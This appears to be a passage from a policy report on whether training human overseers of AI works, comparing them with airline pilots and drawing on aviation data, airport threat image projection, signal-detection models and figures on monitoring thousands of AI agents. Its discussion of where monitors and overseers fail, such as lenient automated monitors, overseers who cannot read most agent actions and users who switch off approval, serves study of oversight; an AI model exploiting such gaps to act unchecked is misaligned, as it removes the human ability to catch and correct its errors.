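These numbers are consistent with the ceiling, since the short course does no better than pilot-grade training and even the best-trained overseers miss ten errors. But the short course still cuts misses from 40 to 25, which is half the improvement that pilot-grade training would bring, probably at a small fraction of the cost. The fact that trained pilots sometimes crash is a poor reason for an employer to refuse the course.

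Different invented numbers would also fit the ceiling. If overseers scored 60 with or without the short course, and 90 only after pilot-grade training, the course would be worthless. The ceiling argument can't be used to tell these two situations apart, because it compares the short course only with more training, not with no training. Someone has to test people who took the course against people who did not to know whether it is worth having.

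Bainbridge gives reasons to expect either result, depending on the task. She thought a very primitive simulator was adequate for teaching the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures were adequate for teaching people to recognise some types of fault from how a control panel looks once its readings settle. A few hours of training might bring most of the benefit for these faults. But she thought fast, accurate reactions require a high-fidelity simulator, and faults that appear only as changes over time require one that reproduces those changes. Training in recognition alone does not teach people to deal with unknown faults or choose the right correction. So a short course for AI overseers could work well for a familiar error, such as an invented citation, but do nothing for one the trainers did not foresee.

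### Whether a training duty can do harm

Some critics of government algorithm policies argue that people cannot do the overseeing that many of these policies prescribe. They say the policies then make faulty or controversial systems look legitimate and give agencies a false sense of security about adopting them. On this account, an overseer who catches a few more errors may still leave the public worse off if the overseer's presence is the reason the agency bought the system.

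Suppose, again with invented figures, that the short course above reassures an employer so much that the employer doubles the number of cases it sends through the AI system. The system makes 200 errors instead of 100, and the trained overseers miss 50 of them, more than the 40 that untrained overseers missed before. In this example, the course does harm if it leads use of the system to grow by more than 60 per cent, even though every overseer has become better at the job. An employer could produce the same effect by dismissing a second reviewer or giving each overseer less time per case. The objection is to the premise that other safeguards stay equal, which a training duty might itself undermine.

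Under the EU AI Act as Laux and Ruschemeier analysed it, a provider may judge for itself that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. They point out that a reviewer with automation bias may adopt the system's suggestion. The provider would then escape the stricter duties for high-risk systems, including the one concerning automation bias, because of a review that this bias had weakened.

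Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that Article 14's duty on awareness of automation bias will do much, and fear that providers will simply send a notice that the bias exists. Awareness may not change behaviour, and the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workloads and working conditions. They argue that Article 14 should instead require measures that reduce the bias, and that deployers should share the responsibility under Article 26(2).

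An authority would struggle to tell whether such measures had worked. One wrong decision seldom proves automation bias, because researchers normally detect a bias from many decisions, often in an experiment. For some decisions, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and an AI system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent fairness threshold set by the system's provider. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is unclear whether they missed an error, so the catch rate for such work depends partly on the definition of an error.

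Elish describes another possible harm, this one to the overseers. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an early account of the idea for general readers, presents Air France 447 as the clearest example.

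According to Elish, aviation rules encourage this outcome. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. An autopilot counts as working correctly under certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so when the hand-over goes badly, the failure is treated as the pilot's.

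Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The Volvo's built-in safety features would probably have stopped the car, but they were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish does not present the driver as blameless, since she may have been looking at her phone, but questions whether anyone should have had that job, given what researchers already knew about sudden hand-overs.

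Elish does not discuss training duties, but her idea easily extends to them. An employer with a signed attendance sheet can claim that the overseer knew the risks and should have caught the error. The AI Act's penalties fall on organisations, which limits the overseer's legal risk, but the overseer can still be publicly blamed or dismissed. Elish also accepts that moral crumple zones do not always form. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the error to its software and the press blamed the computer.

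Defenders of a training duty can reply that these harms come from what employers and the public infer from the training, and that better rules could prevent the inference. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* proposes rules of this kind. Agencies would test whether staff can still detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it. If the tests showed that staff caught 75 per cent of failures, it would be hard for an employer to claim that they caught them all. Agencies would also ask whether staff have enough time for real scrutiny, make sure that staff can override the system in practice, and train them in how people make decisions as well as in how to use the tool.

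Laux and Ruschemeier would also strengthen the duty. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require everywhere.

The reply is persuasive against the claim that a training duty must do harm, but it depends on tests that EU law does not currently require. The critics also lack evidence on whether employers who train their overseers go on to cut other safeguards. Elish's cases show how operators took the blame after accidents, and Laux and Ruschemeier's analysis shows how providers could satisfy the law cheaply, but neither measures what employers do after training. If employers keep the other safeguards, even a short course with a small effect would protect people better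 than no course.

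## The case that the pilots' record shows training works

Supporters of training can object that the ceiling argument relies on accidents, which are a poor sample of what trained people do. Investigators may spend years on one crash, but when a crew notices a wrong mode and corrects it, the flight lands on time and usually nobody else finds out. If such corrections are common, trained pilots may catch nearly every failure, and an AI overseer could perform slightly worse than pilots and still do very well.

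NASA researchers and a pilots' union have argued that crews routinely prevent accidents without anyone recording it. They were writing about aviation, so applying their argument to AI oversight is again this report's reconstruction. Another supporting claim is that when accidents exposed gaps in pilots' training, regulators and airlines closed them.

### Accidents are rare and nobody counts the catches

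IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one for every 759,646 flights. Eight of the 51 were fatal. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*). Flight Safety Foundation reported that ICAO's fatal accident rate was 0.11 per million departures, or about one in nine million, down from 0.27 a year earlier. The two bodies evidently count different events, since IATA's eight fatal accidents would give a rate nearly twice as high. Fatal accidents are so few that a single crash can account for most of a year's deaths. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad killed 260 of the 387 people in ICAO's count.

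These rates cover all accidents, including many unrelated to a misunderstood autopilot. They show that automation surprises rarely end in disaster, but they don't show how many surprises occurred or who dealt with them.

Airline safety analysts know a great deal about the flights that failed and little about the rest. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), compared this gap to one from the Second World War, when military analysts had the reverse problem because they could examine only the aircraft that returned. They mapped the bullet holes and at first wanted to armour the places with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour belonged where the survivors had no holes.

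When Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers, both groups could give specific examples of problems they had prevented. But they considered this part of the job and saw no reason to report it. Some of these corrections do appear in recorded flight data, where the researchers found a crew that had reset the target speed in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. Airlines could in principle search for such corrections, but they rarely do.

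*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by the American pilots' union ALPA, likewise argues that pilots routinely handle malfunctions and automation anomalies without anyone noticing, though the union has an obvious interest in that conclusion. NASA and FAA researchers were more cautious in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which describes a test in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. They noted that people generally accept the well-trained pilot as the centre of aircraft safety, but that nobody can verify this because there are few or no figures on how many accidents crews avert. The same lack of data could also hide many failures that crews missed without crashing.

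### Surprises and malfunctions on ordinary flights

There is some evidence from ordinary flights. For *Automation surprise* (2017), De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each had about three automation surprises a year. The surprise put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, in fewer than 10 per cent of the cases reviewed. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

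For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year (an assumed figure), that is one surprise per 100 flights and an undesired state on fewer than one flight in 1,000. The survey suggests that surprises are a normal part of the job and that crews usually cope with them. But it relies on what pilots remembered, and pilots cannot report a mode error they never noticed.

Less experienced pilots had more surprises, which fits the view that people can learn to avoid them, though experience is not the same as training. Surprises were also more common with more complex flight control modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts attributed the surprises to the complexity of the systems and their interfaces rather than to faults in pilots' thinking.

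The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) provides a larger body of evidence. The group brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, to update a 1996 FAA report on cockpit automation. It reviewed accidents, incidents, interviews and records from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights. The observers found that only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it in the flight management system. Aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights.

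Malfunctions were also a factor in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, but in only 15 per cent of the accidents. The group regarded these incidents as cases in which the pilots had contained the danger. The percentages are not quite comparable, because a "threat" is anything that can complicate a flight and reduce its safety margins. Many of the malfunctions counted as threats may therefore have been trivial, whereas accident investigators list only those that mattered. If the percentages were directly comparable, a flight with a malfunction would be no more likely than any other to end in an accident, which would be an impressive result for the crews.

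Pilots handle most malfunctions with a checklist written for the purpose, but the group was more impressed by cases where no checklist fitted. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow, which was unprecedented. The crew kept the aircraft under control, and it hit the ground with its wings level. They could not have been drilled in that exact failure, so their general skill must have helped.

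The group's findings on modes are less encouraging. After the 1996 report, manufacturers changed some displays, airlines emphasised mode awareness more in training, and some had pilots call out every mode change. The group judged these measures "only partially successful". Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents the group reviewed, and airlines said in interviews that the automation commonly changed mode without a direct command. When observers rated a crew's use of automation during climb and descent as poor or marginal, mode use was a factor in more than 40 per cent of cases.

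Crews who made every required callout and cross-check still became confused about modes. Those who avoided confusion did so by working out beforehand what a mode would do, and they knew and discussed more than the procedures required. Several airlines told the group they had taught pilots to watch the mode labels at the expense of the flight path. These findings support better training more than they support the training pilots were getting. The group warned that the time, methods and content of current courses might be inadequate.

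### What a catch rate of 99.98 per cent would mean

An invented example shows how strong the pilots' record could be. Suppose airlines operate 10 million flights, one in 1,000 brings an automation surprise that needs action, and two of those flights end in a crash. There are 10,000 surprises, and crews avoid a crash in 9,998 of them:

1 − 2 / 10,000 = 99.98%

With a ceiling this high, AI overseers could fall well short of the pilots, at 99 per cent, and still be a strong safeguard.

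The result depends heavily on the assumed number of surprises, which nobody has measured well. If only one flight in 100,000 had a surprise that needed action, there would be 100 surprises, and the same two crashes would imply a success rate of 98 per cent.

The calculation also counts every safe landing as a caught surprise, but a crew may miss a surprise and still land safely because the weather is good, the runway is long or the mode happens to change again. The table keeps the 10,000 surprises and two crashes fixed and varies how often a missed surprise leads to a crash.

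| Missed surprises that end in a crash | Misses needed to produce two crashes | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 80% |

The same accident record could therefore come from nearly perfect crews or from crews who miss one surprise in five. Only the first row supports the 99.98 per cent figure.

There is good evidence that aviation can be this forgiving. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft's speed, rate of descent or configuration is outside set limits when it is close to the ground. Airlines generally tell crews to break off such an approach and go around. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, observers saw crews do so in only 3 per cent of cases. Another 87 per cent ended in a normal landing, and 10 per cent in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, for example by touching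 down slightly long. If safe landings counted as catches, these crews would get credit for the 97 per cent of approaches on which they did not go around as prescribed. Holbrook and colleagues criticised existing classification schemes for confusing good outcomes with good behaviour in this way.

Training does not fully explain the real catches either, because an airliner has two pilots. If each caught 98.6 per cent of surprises and their misses were unrelated, the pair would catch 99.98 per cent and miss 0.02 per cent. An equally skilled AI overseer working alone would miss about 70 times as many failures as the crew. In practice, two pilots look at similar displays and have taken similar courses, so their misses are probably related, and each would have to catch more than 98.6 per cent for the pair to reach 99.98 per cent.

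Aircraft design helps as well. In 2009 Captain Chesley Sullenberger and his first officer landed an Airbus on the Hudson River after birds had disabled both engines. American investigators found that the aircraft's automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle to the airflow also helped in this landing, which many people consider the classic example of pilot skill.

Isolating the effect of training would require comparing crews who differ only in how much training they have had, and airlines cannot put undertrained crews on passenger flights. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, reviewed 20 incident reports and five accident investigations for the FAA. They concluded that experienced crews made sound and timely decisions and that time pressure could harm a crew's response, but they could not draw conclusions about training from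 the incident reports. Researchers can make a fairer comparison in simulators, and have used them to test whether unpredictable practice prepares pilots better.

### Training that changed after accidents

Supporters of training can accept that crews sometimes fail and ask what those crews had been taught. Investigators found gaps in the training of both the Air France 447 and Asiana 214 crews. On this view, a crash shows the limits of a particular syllabus, which can be improved.

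The rules on stalls are the clearest case. In 2009 the captain of Colgan Air 3407, a turboprop approaching Buffalo in New York State, pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning when he should have lowered it. All 49 people aboard and one on the ground died. Pilots at the time usually practised only the approach to a stall, not a full one. Congress ordered the FAA to require more, and a 2013 rule gave airlines until March 2019 to introduce stall and upset exercises. American pilots now repeat these every 24 months.

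The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommended better training in manual flying and mode awareness for the near term, and fewer, simpler modes for the longer term. Its findings led to a broader change, with ACT ARC, a committee of regulators and industry representatives, proposing a philosophy, policy and procedures for managing the flight path in *Recommendation 16-10*. In 2022 the FAA published advisory guidance on manual flying, the use of automation and how one pilot monitors the other, though airlines may meet the underlying rules in other ways. European airlines that use evidence-based training go further by continually revising what their crews practise.

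Nobody has managed to isolate the effect of these reforms on accidents, and Holbrook and colleagues explain why this is so difficult. When fatal accidents happen about once in ten million flights (close to ICAO's 2025 rate), one safety measure can take up to six years to show in the statistics. By then, airlines and manufacturers have made thousands of other changes.

A single good year is easy to overinterpret. Stall and upset training is meant to prevent loss of control in flight, and IATA recorded no accidents of this kind in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. But if such accidents happened at random and averaged two a year (an assumed figure), about one year in seven would have none.

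The longer record doesn't show any more clearly whether training works. In the United States the fatality rate fell by 83 per cent in the decade to 2007, before any of these reforms, under a programme that included new technology and procedures as well as training. IATA put the average accident rate for 2016 to 2025 at 1.31 per million flights, almost the same as the 1.32 for 2025 alone. Training may have prevented some accidents of the kinds it targets without noticeably changing the overall rate.

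Boeing's manual for 737 MAX pilots did not describe MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from them. False readings from a single sensor set it off before the crashes of Lion Air 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019, which killed 346 people. A supporter of training can fairly say that nobody can supervise a system without knowing it exists, but the Ethiopian crew could not regain control even though Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and how to switch it off, after the first crash. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the nose, and regulators required simulator training. Because these changes were made together, later safe flights cannot show how much the redesign and the training each contributed.

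### A pilot-grade regime for AI overseers

People who trust the pilots' record would copy, for AI oversight, the system aviation uses to decide who may fly and to remove pilots who are no longer able to, rather than simply lengthen the AI courses that employers offer now.

An overseer would first have to qualify on a specific AI system. A bank employee who reviews automated credit decisions would learn how the bank's model works, which applicants it tends to misjudge and how to overrule it. The employee would have to requalify if the bank replaced the model or changed it substantially. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's evidence on automation modes suggests such a course should teach people to predict where the system will fail. A checklist on which they confirm that they looked at the output would probably achieve less.

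The employee would then practise on planted failures, which are wrong outputs that the bank had mixed in with the genuine ones. Periodic tests would combine new planted failures with correct outputs, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything. Anyone who failed would, like a pilot, have to stop work until they had retrained and passed. Interface left certificates out of its similar proposal because there was no validated test, but planted failures might provide one.

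The bank would also have to record real errors and revise its training course when reviewers missed them. Otherwise it would copy the pilots' examinations but not the practice of improving them after accidents.

### Planted threat images in airport security

Airports already use much of this scheme with baggage X-ray screeners. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, who studied the technique in 2005, screeners also get a message when they miss a planted item.

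Planted images let the airport calculate each screener's hit rate. They also address the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, because screeners see threats regularly. People are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear, and a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their results.

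Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores reflect real skill. They analysed four years of results from a European airport, with about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study by other researchers had found this link in one data set but not in another, so the larger result is useful support. It shows that the images measure skill, but not how much they improve it.

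Reliable scores require a lot of data. A test's reliability, measured from zero to one, is the extent to which differences between people's scores reflect real differences in skill rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. That is acceptable for a first impression, but for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

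A standard formula gives the number of images this would take. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*r*₂ = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁).

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. At the airport studied, the machines planted threats in 2.9 per cent of bag images, so a screener would examine about 13,000 bags before seeing 390 planted threats. Screeners get through bags quickly, but a credit reviewer who decided 50 cases a day, with errors planted at the same rate, would need about 120 working days to reach 0.8 and more than a working year to reach 0.9. To withdraw someone's permission fairly, an employer would have to plant errors more often or add separate test sessions.

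Planted images also take work to maintain and use, though Buser and colleagues do not estimate what that work costs. The airport kept two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Whenever screeners detected a planted item, they had to examine the bag again without it. Screeners at one airport also judged about a third of the images unrealistic. When every planted image contains a threat, the scores measure how often screeners miss threats but not how often they stop harmless bags. Airports can measure both with stored images of whole bags, some with a threat and some without.

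Someone must also collect and use the results. According to HSToday, the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, had incomplete planted-image data in every year that government auditors examined, from 2009 to 2014. The causes included incompatible software and results that didn't upload automatically. The auditors, GAO (2016), recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand if necessary, and the agency has since complied. Security remained weak, however. A U.S. House hearing record quotes the inspector general's account of covert tests in September 2015, which found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error.

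Planted errors could give people who oversee AI an advantage over pilots. No airline would deliberately put an aircraft into the wrong mode with passengers aboard, so pilots meet most failures only in a simulator, a few times a year. Someone reviewing an AI's credit decisions could meet a planted error every day and get immediate feedback, as long as the software withdrew the false decision before it reached a customer. But an employer can plant only errors it already knows about, and only in work where people agree on the right answer.

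## The case that overseeing AI differs too much from flying

The ceiling argument and the reply to it both rest on the assumption that pilots are a guide to how well AI overseers could do, which people who take a third view deny. A bank employee who doubts a model's credit decision can come back to it later, but a crew that doubts its autopilot has to keep flying the aircraft while it deals with the problem.

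The upper-bound argument assumes that AI failures are at least as hard to catch as cockpit failures, and that overseers have no better safeguards than pilots do. But some differences between the jobs make overseeing AI harder, and others make it easier. Unless the differences that make it harder are known to outweigh the others, overseers could catch a larger or smaller share of failures than pilots do, and the pilots' record sets no upper bound.

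### Time to check and the number of outputs

The Bangalore crew hit the ground ten seconds after discovering which mode their aircraft was in, whereas a decision on a loan application or benefit claim can often wait minutes or days.

How much this helps depends on what the overseer can look at in the time available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, follows Langer and colleagues (2024) in treating monitoring as signal detection. The overseer searches for cues that something is wrong and has to tell them apart from harmless irregularities. According to the framework, people may miss a cue because the interface is poor, because they see it too briefly, or because they lack attention, motivation or training.

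Psychologists have a standard model for such tasks. Suppose an overseer's evidence that an output is wrong averages 0 for correct outputs and *d′* for wrong ones, and varies around each average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer rejects an output when the evidence exceeds a threshold *c*. Then, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

share of errors caught = Φ(*d′* − *c*)

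share of correct outputs rejected = Φ(−*c*).

*d′* measures how well the overseer can tell right from wrong, and *c* measures how much evidence the overseer requires before objecting. If the overseer combines independent, equally informative cues optimally, *d′* grows with the square root of the number of cues, so four cues give twice the *d′* of one. The values below are illustrative.

| Way of checking | *d′* | *c* | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
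|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Four cues | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Four cues, higher threshold | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |

Checking three more cues raises the catch rate from 50 to 84 per cent without more false alarms. A pilot with ten seconds doesn't have time to check them, so an AI overseer with more time has an advantage.

A high volume of outputs can cancel the gain. An overseer who reviews 300 outputs a day, nearly all of them correct, would wrongly question about 48 of them at the lower threshold. At ten minutes each, resolving these would take the whole working day. With the same skill but the higher threshold, the overseer would raise only about seven false alarms but miss half the errors, as many as somebody who looked at a single cue.

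A course that only makes people more suspicious of AI lowers *c*, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. For them to catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the course has to increase *d′* by teaching them which cues to look for.

More time also helps less when the computer makes a decision better than a person can, because the person may then be unable to check it, as Bainbridge objected. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives some medical diagnostic systems as an example. It also cites cases in which operators did identify a system's errors, but reports inconsistent benefits from training overseers or showing them how confident the system is.

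### Errors that never come to light

High volume should give AI overseers one advantage over pilots, which is more practice. The Dutch pilots De Boer and Hurts surveyed had about three automation surprises a year. If 2 per cent of the 300 outputs an overseer reviews each day are wrong, the overseer encounters six errors a day, about the number of surprises those pilots had in two years.

People learn from errors only if they find out about them. An aircraft in the wrong mode usually drifts from its intended speed or height within minutes, and the instruments show it. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it has no repayment record to reveal the mistake. A radiologist who accepts a false all-clear may hear about the tumour years later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital.

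A miss of this kind feels the same to the overseer as a correct decision. She may grow more confident each month without improving, and her employer can't work out her catch rate from ordinary records. Planted errors would only partly make up for this, so pilots clearly get better feedback.

### Knowledge that expires

A type rating stays useful for years because an aircraft's modes rarely change much and the manufacturer documents them. That documentation has had serious gaps, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX, but pilots at least have a fixed design to learn.

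An AI model's behaviour is harder to teach than an aircraft's. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that engineers may be unable to describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data as fully as they specify conventional software. Such a system may also be sensitive to changes in its data, its surroundings or the model itself. A provider can replace the model without changing the overseer's screen.

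Suppose a course teaches overseers where a particular model tends to go wrong, and each quarterly update makes 30 per cent of the remaining lessons obsolete. After a year, about 24 per cent of the lessons (0.7⁴) still apply. An overseer who retrained once a year would spend the last months before each refresher looking for many errors the model no longer makes and missing new ones. If the employer instead repeated a two-day course after every update, each overseer would spend eight working days a year in training.

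An update may also improve the model, so its users could see fewer errors overall while their training covers a smaller share of those that remain. How fast knowledge of a specific system goes out of date in practice is an open question, and the 30 per cent figure is only an assumption.

Some knowledge lasts much longer. A lawyer can look up the cases cited in a legal brief whichever model wrote it. Frequent updates are therefore a reason to teach checks that do not depend on the model, where such checks exist. Updates also make an AI type rating harder to maintain than a pilot's. On this point the ceiling argument seems to set the limit too high for AI overseers, because pilot-grade training requires a system that stays the same long enough for people to learn it.

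The difference between overseeing AI and flying is easy to exaggerate. Pilots work with a stable, documented system and still get confused about its modes, so a system's stability alone does not ensure that its operators understand it.

### One person and many agents

An airliner has two pilots for one set of automation, but one person may supervise several AI agents at once, each taking actions to carry out a task with many steps.

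Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun to publish figures on this. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes tracking how well AI companies oversee their agents. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

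Software does most of the routine monitoring. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. These first go through further automated review, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a person. The employees who direct the agents may also notice problems themselves.

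Anthropic's block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient, because the rate doesn't show how many actions the monitor should have blocked. The figures also come from Anthropic itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices.

We can't tell how many of the 30,000 agents each person oversaw without knowing how many people were directing them. Working hours give a better idea of the ratio. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working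 week to read everything their agents produced.

Unlike aircraft, agents can stop and wait. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, gives the same percentage as a share of delays rather than of session time. On either account, much of the work stops until somebody answers. When an agent waits for approval, its overseer can take as long as she needs, however many agents she oversees.

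The waiting also takes time, and the obvious way to end it is to stop requiring approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by Anthropic of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is close to what a pilot does with an autopilot. The extra interruptions suggest that they are still paying attention, but they now have to notice problems while the agent keeps working.

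### A caseworker with an hour and an engineer with six agents

Two invented cases show how differently these features can combine.

A caseworker in a child-protection office receives a report about a family, along with a low AI risk score of 20 out of 100. She has an hour. She knows from a short course that the score draws only on local records, and the file shows that the family moved from another county two months ago. She calls that county, learns of two earlier referrals that were not in the model's data, and overrides the score.

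She has caught the error with very little training on the AI system. She needed one fact about its inputs, her professional knowledge and time to make a call. The same check would work after an update, as long as the model still used only local records. For errors of this type, her catch rate might well exceed the pilots' rate for automation surprises, in which case the ceiling argument would be too pessimistic about her. Physicians who review an AI system's suggestions one patient at a time do similar work, and researchers have run trials on whether training helps them.

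She could easily lose her advantage. If the office gave her 60 cases a day, she would have eight minutes for each and would probably stop telephoning. She would also struggle to learn from outcomes. If a score of 20 means that one in five such families later comes to serious harm, what happens to a single family doesn't prove the score right or wrong.

An engineer supervises six programming agents that she allows to act without her approval. Each agent changes the software every ten minutes, and she needs five minutes to read a change properly. The agents therefore make 36 changes an hour, and she can read 12. While she reads one, the other agents keep working, sometimes building on a mistake she has not yet reached. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January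 2026.

If she chooses what to read at random and recognises 90 per cent of the errors in front of her, her catch rate is

12/36 × 90% = 30%.

Perfect training would raise this to 33 per cent. Cutting the number of agents from six to three would double it to 60 per cent without any training. Software that ranked the changes well enough to put two thirds of the errors among the 12 she reads would do the same.

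The ceiling argument's conclusion is true of this engineer, since she catches a smaller share than pilots plausibly do, but it doesn't help an employer plan. An employer who inferred from the pilots' record that she would do only slightly worse than a good crew would be badly wrong, and sending her on a longer course would gain three percentage points at most. She has one advantage over a pilot, because she can undo many bad changes to a program after she finds them, though she can't recall an email that an agent has sent to a customer.

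The table shows whether each feature helps or hurts these two overseers compared with an airline crew.

| Feature | Airline crew | Caseworker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Sometimes seconds | An hour (helps) | As long as she likes if agents wait (helps); little if they don't (hurts) |
| Volume | A few surprises a year | A few cases a day (helps) | 36 changes an hour (hurts) |
| System | Certified and documented | May change, but her check survives (little effect) | May change, along with its typical errors (hurts) |
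| Feedback | Usually within minutes | Late or never (hurts) | Quick if a test fails, otherwise uncertain (mixed) |
| Staffing | Two people, one aircraft | One person, one case, colleagues nearby (little effect) | One person, six agents (hurts) |
| Undoing an error | Often impossible near the ground | Possible until the office acts on the score (helps) | Often possible (helps) |

The third view is right that no single figure from aviation could describe both the engineer and the caseworker. But the differences between their jobs also explain some of the pilots' failures. Bainbridge's account of why people miss rare faults on a quiet display applies to the engineer when her agents run for 45 minutes without incident, and hardly at all to the caseworker, who has the file open and the telephone in her hand. Aviation can therefore help an employer predict which AI oversight jobs will go badly,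 but not what share of errors the people in them will catch.

### AI in the cockpit

Aviation's own regulators have to decide how much of their existing approach still works for AI. EASA sorts AI systems into levels, starting with Level 1, where the system assists a person. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, as part of what EASA calls human-AI cooperation or collaboration. A Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention.

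In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency was still moving towards those requirements in September 2026. In a technical paper released for comment in June, EASA also considered Level 3 and operations in which the human user is at a distance or absent.

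EASA wants new specifications, which supports the view that AI differs from older automation, but it is keeping much of aviation's method. It still expects a defined human role with training, alerts and a means of override, and says that AI cannot lower safety expectations. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It would be less strict with some tools that aviation organisations use on the ground, which may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. The caseworker's telephone call is a partial check of this sort, but the engineer has no time for such a check on most of her agents' changes.

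In air traffic control simulations, researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, paired human controllers with a digital controller that performs some tasks itself and coordinates with its human partner over who does what. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that the teams handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. This gain in capacity doesn't show how many of the digital controller's mistakes the human would catch, particularly with up to a quarter more aircraft to follow.

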